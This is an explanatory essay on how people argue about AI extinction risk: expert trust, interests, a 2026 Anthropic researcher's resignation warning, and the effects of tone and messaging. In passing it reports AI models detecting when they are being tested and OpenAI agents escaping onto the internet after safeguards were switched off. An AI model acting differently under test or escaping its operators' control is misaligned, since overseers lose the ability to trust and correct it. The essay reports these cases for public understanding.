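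Sceptics also accuse AI safety advocates of crying wolf. Their favourite example is GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI at first considered too dangerous to release in full. The company was worried about misinformation and similar misuse, not extinction. When one advocate asked Twitter users for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed, none of the replies qualified. However, fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them shared the advocate's views. The replies did include examples of excessive demands, such as a non-profit's 2023 proposal for strict rules on a class of models that included some already in public use without any catastrophe.

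A lack of failed predictions is less impressive if the predictions can't fail for a long time. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so his prediction can't be proven wrong until 2043. The advocate who asked for failed predictions accepted a stricter test, agreeing that it would be fair to call the concern a false alarm if no AI capable of disempowering humanity had appeared within ten years.

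The record of past alarms supports different conclusions about AI depending on which cases people compare it with. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance of something that has never happened by dividing one by the number of past cases plus two. If AI is like 100 earlier technologies that didn't wipe us out, the rule gives it a 1 in 102 chance of doing so, or about 1 per cent. If it belongs with only three inventions that could plausibly have killed most of humanity, the chance is 1 in 5. Neither estimate deserves much trust, and the twentyfold difference between them comes entirely from the choice of cases.

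Someone who looked instead at scientists' warnings about industrial products would find several that were right. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer, eleven years before other scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. People who fear AI also choose convenient cases when they point out that more intelligent species, above all humans, have wiped out less intelligent ones. Richards and colleagues give a counterexample from the Late Devonian period, when the spread of plants probably helped cause the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of which were presumably more intelligent than plants.

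A history of extinction warnings also can't include a correct one, because nobody would be left to write it. If humanity had faced ten dangers, each with a 5 per cent chance of ending it, we would have had about a 60 per cent chance of surviving them all, and might then remember them as ten false alarms. Our survival so far is decent evidence against the claim that every new technology will probably kill us, but much weaker evidence against the claim that one of them has a 5 per cent chance of doing so.

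### What the two sides disagree about

Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong developed a method for finding where two arguments diverge. In *Why They Disagree*, first released in 2025 and revised in September 2026, they apply it to nearly all episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast up to March 2026. Two AI models separately broke down each guest's statements about AI's risks into conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. A third model compared the two versions and produced the final one. Every premise belonged to one of five types: a present fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement.

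This produced 1,943 conclusions, 209 of them about existential risk. Koçak and colleagues paired each of the 87 optimistic conclusions on that subject with each of the 106 pessimistic ones, excluding pairs from the same speaker. In 82 per cent of the 9,182 pairs, the models classified the two conclusions as incompatible. The researchers then looked for "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled something else first.

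| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Guests talked about present facts more than anything else but disagreed about them much less than chance would predict. They disagreed mainly about what AI will be able to do and what would follow. Definitions account for the rest of the disagreement.

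One pair is Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, who both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, with people's own AI assistants blocking manipulative AI the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control would require complex software to stay free of errors for a century or more, and that humanity would get no second chance after a failure. Across the whole group, pessimists most often argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave no place for people. Optimists most often saw no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Others argued that AI would lack the drives evolution gave animals, because people design it.

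Guests who discussed AI companions disagreed more about values and definitions, such as whether a relationship with a chatbot counts as a real one. But there were too few of these guests to rule out chance.

The models seem to have extracted the arguments reliably. Two doctoral students checked 200 of them, found nothing invented and accepted 196 without reservation. However, the students had already found more problems in an earlier version's output from the same 30 summaries, so the test was not entirely new. They also checked only the extraction of arguments, not the sorting of disagreements. The small share of value judgements needs careful interpretation too. Very few people on podcasts argue in favour of human extinction, so agreement that it would be bad is to be expected. People may still disagree about how much medical progress they would give up to reduce the risk, and a study of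 opinions about the risk itself would capture little of that disagreement.

Koçak and colleagues hope that new evidence can narrow disagreements about forecasts and causes more easily than disagreements about values. That may take a long time when the forecasts are about systems that don't exist yet. They cite another project in which small groups of experts with opposing views on AI risk discussed their differences for months. Those experts also disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and their views had barely converged by the end.

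## Why the argument turns to who is speaking

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, people were soon discussing his age, his rank and his shares. Most readers had little else to go on, even if this can look like dodging the subject. They couldn't examine the models he had worked on, or work out for themselves whether a system more capable than people would obey them, but they could ask whether he was in a position to know and whether he had a reason to mislead them.

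*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two ways to choose between experts who contradict each other, which are to assess the issue yourself or to assess how reliable the experts are. The first is unpromising because the experts' training gives them a large advantage. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) examines how well a layperson can choose by assessing the experts.

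### What a layperson can go on

Goldman compares the layperson to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was really there and has good eyesight. For experts, Goldman lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments they give for their own view and against their rivals'
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of them by others, including degrees and other credentials
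- their interests and biases
- their track records

Laypeople have trouble judging arguments because many of the statements in them are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a layperson can't tell from personal knowledge whether they are true. Coxon's remark in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that AI models can detect when people are testing them is esoteric for most readers. They can find a similar statement in the International AI Safety Report, but then they are relying on another authority. Goldman thinks a layperson can still learn from watching a debate, because an expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who leaves some unanswered. He warns that speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge, since people can practise them. This matters for AI because LessWrong users have been practising replies to the standard objections since 2009, while many critics write one article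 and go back to other work.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they influence one another. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some technology is dangerous. An expert, X, warns about dangerous technologies 80 per cent of the time and about safe ones 40 per cent of the time. X's warning is twice as likely if the danger is real, so it should raise the reader's estimate from 10 to about 18 per cent. If a second expert, Y, is just as reliable and reached the same conclusion independently, the estimate should rise to about 31 per cent. If Y repeats whatever X says, the estimate should stay at about 18 per cent.

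In Goldman's analysis, the weight of the two warnings is the product of two ratios:

P(X warns | danger) / P(X warns | no danger) × P(Y warns | X warns, danger) / P(Y warns | X warns, no danger)

For a blind follower, the second ratio is 1 divided by 1, which changes nothing. The ratio is also 1 for someone who copies X only 40 per cent of the time, as long as when he copies doesn't depend on the truth. Goldman concludes that laypeople can't simply side with the larger group, because a smaller one may be more reliable and more independent.

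AI safety researchers form a close-knit community with shared reading and jargon, so agreement among a hundred of them is much weaker evidence than a hundred independent judgements. The same is true of agreement among sceptics who repeat a few well-known critics. An outside reader can rarely tell how many people on either side thought the matter through for themselves.

Credentials help a little more, but there is no credential for forecasting extinction. Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize shows that he made important discoveries about machine learning, not that he can predict how governments would react to a dangerous machine. Goldman distinguishes between a strong and a weak sense of "expert". An expert in the strong sense holds many true beliefs about the main questions in a field, while an expert in the weak sense knows the evidence, the arguments and what other researchers make of them. Many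 people are experts on AI extinction in the weak sense, including some who contradict each other. Nobody has been able to show that they are experts in the strong sense, because nobody knows yet whether AI will cause extinction.

Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence. Few people can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone in the city that day can look up and see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. People who warned early that AI would become good at hacking have begun to build such a record, now that government testers have measured AI's hacking ability. It is unclear how much this should make others trust what they say about extinction.

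### Who gets to count as an expert

If the public mostly judges the source, then people on both sides have a reason to argue about who counts as a proper source. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) observed that philosophers had not agreed on what separates science from non-science, yet schools teach chemistry rather than alchemy and research funders pay physicists rather than psychics. Scientists draw the line in practice by crediting science with selected qualities that their rivals appear to lack, which Gieryn calls boundary work. Those who succeed gain authority, jobs and money, and protect their work from political interference.

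Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, who gave public lectures at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, when paid work in science was scarce. Tyndall's rivals were the clergy and engineers. The clergy still had great authority over how people explained nature, and officials called for national days of prayer against cattle plague and cholera. Tyndall encouraged an experiment in which the nation would pray for the patients of one hospital and researchers would compare its death rates before and after, but nobody carried it out. Engineers were rivals because many Britons believed that steam engines and telegraphs owed more to self-taught craftsmen than to scientists. According to Gieryn, scientists can describe science as empirical or theoretical, pure or applied, and they choose whichever description best separates them from the rival they face.

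Some sceptics describe AI company staff as religious believers. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, guesses that a "technological salvation ideology" drives the companies and that their staff see themselves in some sense as prophets of a digital god. He presents his own doubts as those of many computer scientists without formal ties to Silicon Valley.

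On the other side, some people treat closeness to the technology as the mark of an expert. Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's *Newsnight* that when the experts give such warnings, you'd have to be a "moron" not to listen. Roman Yampolskiy's comparison of sceptics to climate change deniers restricted expertise further, to the AI safety community, so that anyone outside it counted as a denier or an amateur, whatever they knew about AI.

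Boundary work can be correct, as when chemists keep alchemy out of the syllabus, so pointing it out doesn't refute the person doing it. Newport could be right that the staff of AI companies are in the grip of an ideology, but he would need evidence about how they form their beliefs, and he offers this part of his case as a guess. His essay also makes a technical argument, which readers can assess separately, that the danger comes from one narrow type of system. In these systems, a program repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries out its answers for days, with hacking tools and no supervision. He doubts that such systems can become superintelligent, but thinks they can do great harm and that companies should stop making them more powerful.

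### Who gains from a warning, and who gains from doubt

People on forums often say that AI companies talk about extinction to sell their products. Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, lists three versions of the charge: the warnings might advertise how powerful the technology is, present the speakers as its safest guardians, or encourage regulation that suits the leading companies.

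AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that monitors automated decision-making, published a fuller version of this argument in April 2026. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, starts with the tobacco executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to bad news about smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives do something new by talking about future catastrophe so that discrimination and deepfakes seem minor, and so that only the makers of AI seem able to control it. He points out that the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 didn't pause, and that a US government document from 2016 and a European Commission one from 2021 left societal collapse off their lists of AI risks. By September 2023 the Commission's president was repeating the extinction statement and praising voluntary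 rules that the companies had designed. Kayser-Bril thinks the executives more likely saw that the story worked and kept telling it than planned it at a secret meeting.

The timing fits his account, but it also fits a simpler one. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2021 document and the 2023 speech and changed many people's minds about what AI could do. His comparison with nuclear power also weakens his argument. He notes that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe, which suggests that companies usually expect to lose business if people think their product could be deadly. People on mailing lists were also discussing the fear before there was anything to sell, although executives can exploit a fear they didn't invent.

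Warnings can also drive customers away from AI companies. The week Coxon resigned, the head of a firm that sells compliance software to medical device makers said about half his customers had raised anxieties about AI, according to the Hindustan Times. Newport welcomed a call to boycott Anthropic's and OpenAI's products. But the idea that a product might end civilisation may also impress investors, and both companies were about to sell shares to the public. Nobody has measured whether the effect on investors is larger than the effect on customers.

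Readers of Newport's essay argued about the regulation theory in the comments. One thought the large companies wanted rules that would keep competitors out. Another replied that the cost of computing power already did so, and that rules would add very little. A third answered that anyone with money can buy computing power, but a start-up would also need a specialised legal department to show that it wasn't "building Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

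All three have a point, and whether a rule favours the leading companies depends on its design. If compliance costs every company $5 million a year, the rule favours the leaders, because a firm with $10 billion in revenue loses 0.05 per cent of it and one with $50 million loses 10 per cent. A rule that applies only to the most powerful models, or a pause in training them, mostly burdens the leaders. An agreement among rivals to slow down, which Anthropic told Ghaffary it would welcome, is harder to classify because it would delay their best products but also spare them an expensive race.

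Sceptics have interests as well. When Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of trying to get open models regulated out of existence, he worked for Meta, which released open models. Founders of AI start-ups could lose money if customers or lawmakers become afraid of AI. Academics compete with safety researchers for grants, attention and government advisory posts. People on both sides also have books to sell. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Nate Soares co-wrote, sold more copies on the day after Coxon's post than it usually does in a week, and the linguist Emily Bender co-wrote a 2025 book against AI hype.

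To show how much funding can matter, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by non-profits, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. It is obvious which conclusion a drug company would prefer. But people disagree about whether an AI company gains or loses when its staff call its product deadly, so knowing who pays the speaker doesn't tell a reader how to correct for the speaker's financial interest.

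Goldman advises trusting the unbiased expert over the biased one, other things being equal. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what we should do when every expert may be biased, or when we can't tell which ones are, and suspects that this is our usual situation. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, adds that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as everyone else. If we dismissed everyone with an interest in the question, we would have almost nobody left to listen to.

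### Telling sincerity from strategy

A warning is more likely to be sincere if the speaker gave something up, held the view before it was useful to them, or supports rules that would hurt their own side. The best evidence is what people say in private. Historians know that the tobacco companies' doubts were strategic because lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents. If AI executives warned of extinction in public but mocked the idea in their emails, similar documents would show that the warnings were insincere.

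People can sincerely hold a belief that serves their interests. Gieryn describes two old theories of why groups hold the beliefs they do. One is that the beliefs serve the group's interests, and the other is that they ease a strain in its members' lives. He accepts the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's suggestion that a belief can do both. For example, someone who builds a technology they fear is under strain. They can sincerely believe that a less careful company would otherwise build it first, and that belief both relieves the strain and justifies a well-paid job.

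Sincerity doesn't make a claim true, either. A roofer who wants to sell you a new roof may be right that yours leaks, and a neighbour with nothing to sell may be honestly mistaken. Evidence of strategy is a good reason to stop relying on someone's word, but finding out whether the claim is true still means looking at the roof or asking somebody else.

### What Jacob Coxon wrote

Several people had left AI companies with warnings before Coxon did. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely. A year later, Jan Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". In July 2026, over 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for pacing AI development.

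Coxon was a 27-year-old Briton with a background in mathematics. For three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, he had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He had changed companies because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of his interview with the *Wall Street Journal*.

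On Tuesday 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that could improve itself. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes his prediction of "superhuman systems that can hack anything". He said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports his claim that many executives choose careful words for the press and that he has heard the same people express fear in private.

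He also tried to explain why people who believed this kept building. The Turkish translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* covers most of the thread. He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully taken in the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them but wanted to get there first because they didn't trust anyone else to act responsibly. He called this an arrogant gamble for a private company to make. He was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down, but thought that preventing a global race might require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

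His accusation was narrower than some of the headlines suggested. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he never called the companies' safety work fake, only inadequate under such pressure. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but he feared it would have to later, and thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" within the company about OpenAI and China.

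Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. Leaving cost him those shares, which counts against the idea that he was trying to raise the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might gain value if warnings like his work as advertising, or lose value if they lead to a slowdown. He also became famous overnight, but he told the *Journal* that he hadn't expected the response, and earlier resignations had given him little reason to expect it.

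### The colleagues who backed him

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He personally thought the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was doing its best, but said it had no plan yet for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. A third researcher there, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

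Coxon made two kinds of claim, and his colleagues' support is stronger evidence for one than for the other. When he said that people at AI companies fear extinction, he was reporting what he had seen and heard, like Goldman's eyewitness. Three colleagues said the same about themselves and those around them, which is good evidence that he was right. They also put their names to statements that could embarrass their employer. However, Marks gave no figures for senior staff, and an anonymous survey of employees would be a better test.

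They were forecasting whether AI will kill everyone, not reporting something they had witnessed. They shared an employer, colleagues and probably much of their reading, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people who had reached the same view separately. Hinton told *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". This adds a little more evidence, since Hinton worked elsewhere and had already put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent.

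People soon conflated Coxon's and Hubinger's claims, although they cover different periods. Coxon's runs to the end of the decade, which was about four years away, while Hubinger's covers ten years, to 2036. If the danger were spread evenly, a 10 per cent chance over ten years would mean just over 4 per cent by the end of 2030. Hubinger's figure is still much more alarming than the same number from a typical AI researcher in a survey, because the main survey question set no deadline and also counted outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered.

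### Why this warning spread

Coxon's post drew 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and roughly 1 million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours. These figures count how often X displayed a post, not how many people read or believed it, but the differences are too large to dismiss. They also don't follow seniority, since Leike had helped to lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence and Coxon was a little-known researcher.

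Lichtenberg finds the argument much the same as before, but made in different circumstances. Opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face followed in July. He also offers a less flattering explanation, Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascade, in which people find a belief more plausible after hearing it often and then repeat it to others, so that it keeps spreading without any new evidence.

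A related process, the information cascade, can mislead even people who reason well. Suppose that everyone forms a private impression of whether AI is dangerous, that each impression has a two-in-three chance of being right, and that people announce their verdicts in turn. If the first two people say "dangerous", a third whose own impression is "safe" will also say "dangerous", because two impressions outweigh one. Everyone after her reasons the same way. By the thousandth verdict the agreement seems overwhelming, but only the first two verdicts added any information. The chance that both were right is 4 in 9 and the chance that both were wrong is 1 in 9, so cascades that start this way are false one time in five.

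In this example, everyone from the third person on is one of Goldman's copiers, who would say the same thing whether or not the danger was real. More copiers give a reader no further evidence, although true claims in the example still start cascades four times as often as false ones. The belief that AI risk is a marketing stunt can spread the same way, for instance on Bluesky.

Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, declared an emergency. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Their statements show that the warning had become politically safe to repeat.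 Like other laypeople, most of these politicians had to rely on someone else's judgment of the risk.

### The objections to Coxon and Hubinger

Some critics objected that Coxon was junior. Prospect found it odd that a junior researcher had set off the debate, and called him and Hubinger foot soldiers. Someone four months into a job may know little about what executives think in private, so Coxon's remarks about them deserve caution. But he had helped train these models for three years and could describe what his colleagues believed. The objection also doesn't apply well to Hubinger, who leads a research team working on this problem.

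The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but objects that nobody asked them for their reasons. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he cited the Hugging Face attack, an example Ball says anyone could have given without inside knowledge. Nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his 10 per cent either. The complaint is fair, because arguments come first on Goldman's list and the public heard a number and a job title instead.

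Ball's article goes further and claims that working in the industry makes people less reliable judges of AI, but it doesn't compare insiders' past predictions with outsiders', which would be necessary to show this. The claim is plausible, because people who expect AI to change everything are more likely to apply for jobs at Anthropic, and most of us overrate the importance of our own work. Ball points to the same tendency in an optimist, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. But people's views of AI also affect who stays outside the industry, and outsiders see new models later.

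He also cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says OpenAI's agents got out because the company had switched off safeguards and left them a route to the internet. She says staff could have turned the agents off at any time if they had been paying attention. Her account corrects reports that a machine had "gone rogue", but it is less reassuring than it sounds because OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents.

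Emily Bender objects to the journalists as much as to the speakers. In Prospect, she laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She says people from the industry get a respectful hearing whether they predict paradise or doom, while critics go unheard or appear only in the "sceptics box". She wants many kinds of expertise in the discussion. The extinction claim supports her view, because it combines predictions about software, the economy, military security and politics, and an AI engineer has special knowledge of only the first. By the same reasoning, a linguist such as Bender has special knowledge of only part of it. Her argument is a good reason to put more people on the programme, but it doesn't help viewers decide which of them to believe.

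### After the resignation

The attention benefited people who had given the same warning for years. The head of Palisade Research, a safety non-profit that depends mainly on grants, received several individual donations in two days, including one of $40,000. Allies of the Trump administration and of the technology industry suggested that such groups had planned the resignation with Coxon to win favourable regulation, and cited the groups' old ties to staff at the AI companies. Coxon said that he had consulted others who had left AI companies, but that the decision was his own. Messages between him and the groups could show whether they had planned the resignation together, but not whether the warning was accurate.

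The same week, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who advises the American government, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit. He said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. His new position gave him inside knowledge and a conflict of interest, so readers could cite it to support or dismiss what he said.

Coxon did make one forecast that people may be able to check without knowing how a model works. He told the *Journal* that AI was on course for some of the most aggressive scenarios, in which things could be out of control by the end of 2027. The word "could" makes the forecast harder to prove wrong, but if AI systems are still doing what people tell them in January 2028, readers will have a reason to trust his next one less.

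## Why the argument turns to tone

A speaker with good credentials and nothing to gain can still lose an argument about AI because of how they sound. Listeners may think that someone who talks calmly about human extinction doesn't mean it, or that someone who sounds frightened has lost their judgement. Listening for tone is natural, but tone is less informative in a forum thread than in a doctor's office. A doctor's worried voice can tell a patient more than the words do because the doctor has seen the test results, whereas most people in a thread have seen nothing that the others couldn't look up.

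### The double bind

In 1956, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson and his colleagues introduced the term "double bind" for a situation in which someone faces conflicting demands and does wrong whichever one they meet. People who warn about extinction from AI face a mild version of this. When David Krueger said that superhuman AI would "eat the earth", he seemed crazy to his labmates in Montreal. People who use milder language face the opposite objection. A Substack writer, as summarised in the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, asks what moral framework would let people who truly expected extinction do no more than write op-eds.

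Someone can expect AI to cause a catastrophe and still believe that violence is wrong, or that it wouldn't help because the AI companies would add security and carry on. Most people who feared nuclear war in the 1980s marched, lobbied and voted, and few observers concluded that they weren't really afraid. How people respond to a danger depends on what they think is right and what they think will work, as well as on how likely they think the danger is.

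The two objections also can't both count against the risk. Suppose a reader knows only that somebody has issued a warning, and puts the chance that the danger is serious at 20 per cent. Suppose 60 per cent of such warnings sound alarmed and the rest sound calm. Her estimates after hearing the tone must average 20 per cent, because if she expected the tone to change her estimate on average, she should have changed it already. If an alarmed tone lowers her estimate to 15 per cent, a calm one must raise it to 27.5 per cent (0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 27.5 = 20). A reader who would lower her estimate either way isn't learning anything from the tone.

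Different people often make the two objections, and each person may be consistent, but the speaker still has to deal with both in the same thread. Sceptics have a similar problem, since they seem complacent if they dismiss the danger calmly and in denial if they dismiss it angrily.

### Three complaints about tone

People who object to someone's tone may mean that it is rude, that it overstates how sure anyone can be, or that it will have bad effects. Rewriting a comment in neutral language helps to tell these complaints apart. For example, an invented post might read, "Wake up, you morons, AI is going to kill every one of us by 2030." A polite version would be, "I am certain that AI will cause human extinction by 2030." The rewrite removes the insult but keeps the certainty, and it could still terrify a vulnerable reader.

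Only the complaint about certainty bears on whether the claim is true. People who make it are asking what evidence supports the number, and none of the surveys or tests of AI supports one close to 100 per cent. But showing that the writer shouldn't be certain doesn't settle whether the chance is 10 per cent, 1 per cent or far less. The same complaint applies to overconfident sceptics, such as the commenter on Bruce Schneier's blog who called AI "totally risk-free to humans".

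People who accept a warning can still complain that it has bad effects. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write that logical analysis and leading experts support the claim that AI poses existential risks. But they suspect that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes most people defensive. Researchers would have to study readers to test that suspicion, and the results would not show whether AI poses existential risks.

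Rudeness also matters because it drives people out of a discussion, and those who leave may include the ones with the best objections. Moderators can reasonably remove an abusive comment even if it is true.

### "Doomer" and its counterparts

The word "doomer" predates the current argument about AI. In the 2000s, people on peak oil forums used it for those who expected industrial society to collapse when oil ran short, and in 2018 it became the name of an internet meme about a gloomy young man.

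Journalists define "doomer" in different ways when they write about AI. Fortune (2026) describes "AI doomers" as people who believe that AI poses an existential threat to society. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) describes them as an influential community in the technology world that studies and warns about extreme outcomes from superintelligent AI. The first definition might include most of the 63 per cent of Americans who told Politico's pollsters that they saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, while the second covers a tiny fraction of them. A critic who blames "doomers" for something that a few people did can therefore leave everyone who worries about AI feeling accused.

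Supporters of the AI industry use the word to dismiss people who want AI development to slow down, and sceptics use it to dismiss people who believe AI will become very powerful. Some people who are called this have adopted the word themselves, as Krueger did in the title of his memoir. That makes it somewhat less insulting, but it still suggests a gloomy temperament more than an estimate of risk.

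That suggestion makes the label useful in an argument, because if someone's pessimism explains their opinion, nobody needs to examine their reasons. The label also covers very different opinions. "Doomer" can mean a person who puts the risk at 2 per cent and wants some money for research, or one who is sure that everyone will die. The first has to explain that she isn't the second before she can return to her point. Accelerationists also say "decel", short for decelerationist, which is just as dismissive but refers to a policy that people can argue about.

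People worried about AI also label their opponents. They call sceptics "deniers", which compares them to people who reject climate science, or accuse them of taking "copium", an imaginary drug for those who can't face bad news. Accelerationists chose the name "e/acc", but their opponents prefer "tech bros" or, in harsher posts, "omnicidal". Trippenbach and colleagues quote a focus group member who said that the tech bros "just see dollar signs". Some safety advocates call everyone outside their circle "normies", which is friendlier but implies that ordinary people hold their opinions because they haven't heard the arguments.

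Each of these labels may fit some people. A few accelerationists seem unmoved by the prospect of machines replacing humanity, and some people who warn about AI were gloomy long before they heard of it. But a person can be right about AI whether they are gloomy or cheerful.

### Rude comments and frightening messages

The best-known experiment on rude comments was about nanotechnology. In a study first published in 2013, Ashley Anderson and colleagues had 1,183 Americans read the same neutral blog post about silver nanoparticles, which kill germs but may harm the environment. Below the post, some saw polite comments, while others saw comments with insults, such as calling people who didn't see the benefits idiots.

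Supporters and opponents of nanotechnology were further apart in how risky they thought it was after reading rude comments than after reading polite ones. Anderson and colleagues called this the "nasty effect". The insults did not make participants as a whole see more or less risk. That September, the magazine *Popular Science* cited the research when it closed the comments on most of its new articles.

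Leonie Rösner and colleagues reported in 2016 that uncivil comments gave readers more hostile thoughts but didn't make their emotions or their own comments more hostile. In a 2018 paper, Anderson and several of her earlier co-authors found that rude comments under a neutral article made readers think the article itself was biased. This result may matter more for AI because, if it carries over, a thread full of insults could damage the reputation of a careful report linked at the top.

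These results may not carry over to arguments about AI, because none of the experiments was about AI. Most Americans knew little about nanotechnology, so their opinions of it were probably easier to change than opinions of AI are today. The participants also read one page of comments from strangers, whereas forum regulars read thousands and get used to the forum's tone.

A message can be frightening without being rude, and Trippenbach and colleagues tested whether frightening messages make people act. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages and asking which would make them most likely to do something such as sign a petition, and which least likely.

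Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and those about existential risk came last overall. According to the paper's summary, they came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second to last in some other groups.

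Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation and the others for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They say they want to mobilise the public to demand regulation of AI. They believe in the extinction risk, so they had no obvious reason to make it look unpersuasive, but they did have a reason to welcome the result because it supports their recommended strategy of campaigning on nearer harms and using the resulting laws against larger ones too.

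The main weakness of the test is that it used only three messages per theme, although each message appeared about 3,500 times. With so few, one badly written message can give a whole theme a poor result, and this seems to have happened to mental health. One of its messages was a short story about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, people chose the theme as best and as worst about equally often.

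The test also made people choose between messages, so it cannot show whether a message about extinction that loses to one about jobs would still prompt more people to act than no message at all. And participants only predicted what would make them act. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the extinction message's low score partly to people's wish to avoid thinking about death, though they admit they have no direct evidence of this for AI. People may instead find extinction less likely than losing their jobs.

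The result is relevant to the argument about tone because the messages also differed in approach. Some stated a risk, while others appealed to consensus or told a story. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, the theme mattered more than the approach. If so, campaigners who keep rewording their warnings about extinction may gain less than they hope. Frightening messages may have other effects even if they don't lead to action. In the Zurich experiments on distraction, headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of it.

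### When experts sound calmer than they are

Readers who treat a calm tone as a sign of low concern may misjudge scientists in particular. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and scepticism, and they may lose more credibility for a dramatic prediction that fails than for a modest one that turns out too low. Brysse and colleagues thought this could lead scientists to understate a danger without meaning to mislead.

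One of their examples is sea level rise. In 2007 the United Nations' climate panel projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range left out any future speeding up of the flow of ice into the sea, because the models of the time couldn't predict it reliably. The panel said so, but a hurried reader could easily take 59 centimetres as the worst case. The panel's next report, in 2013, included an estimate for the faster ice flow and gave a range of about 26 to 82 centimetres for roughly the same period.

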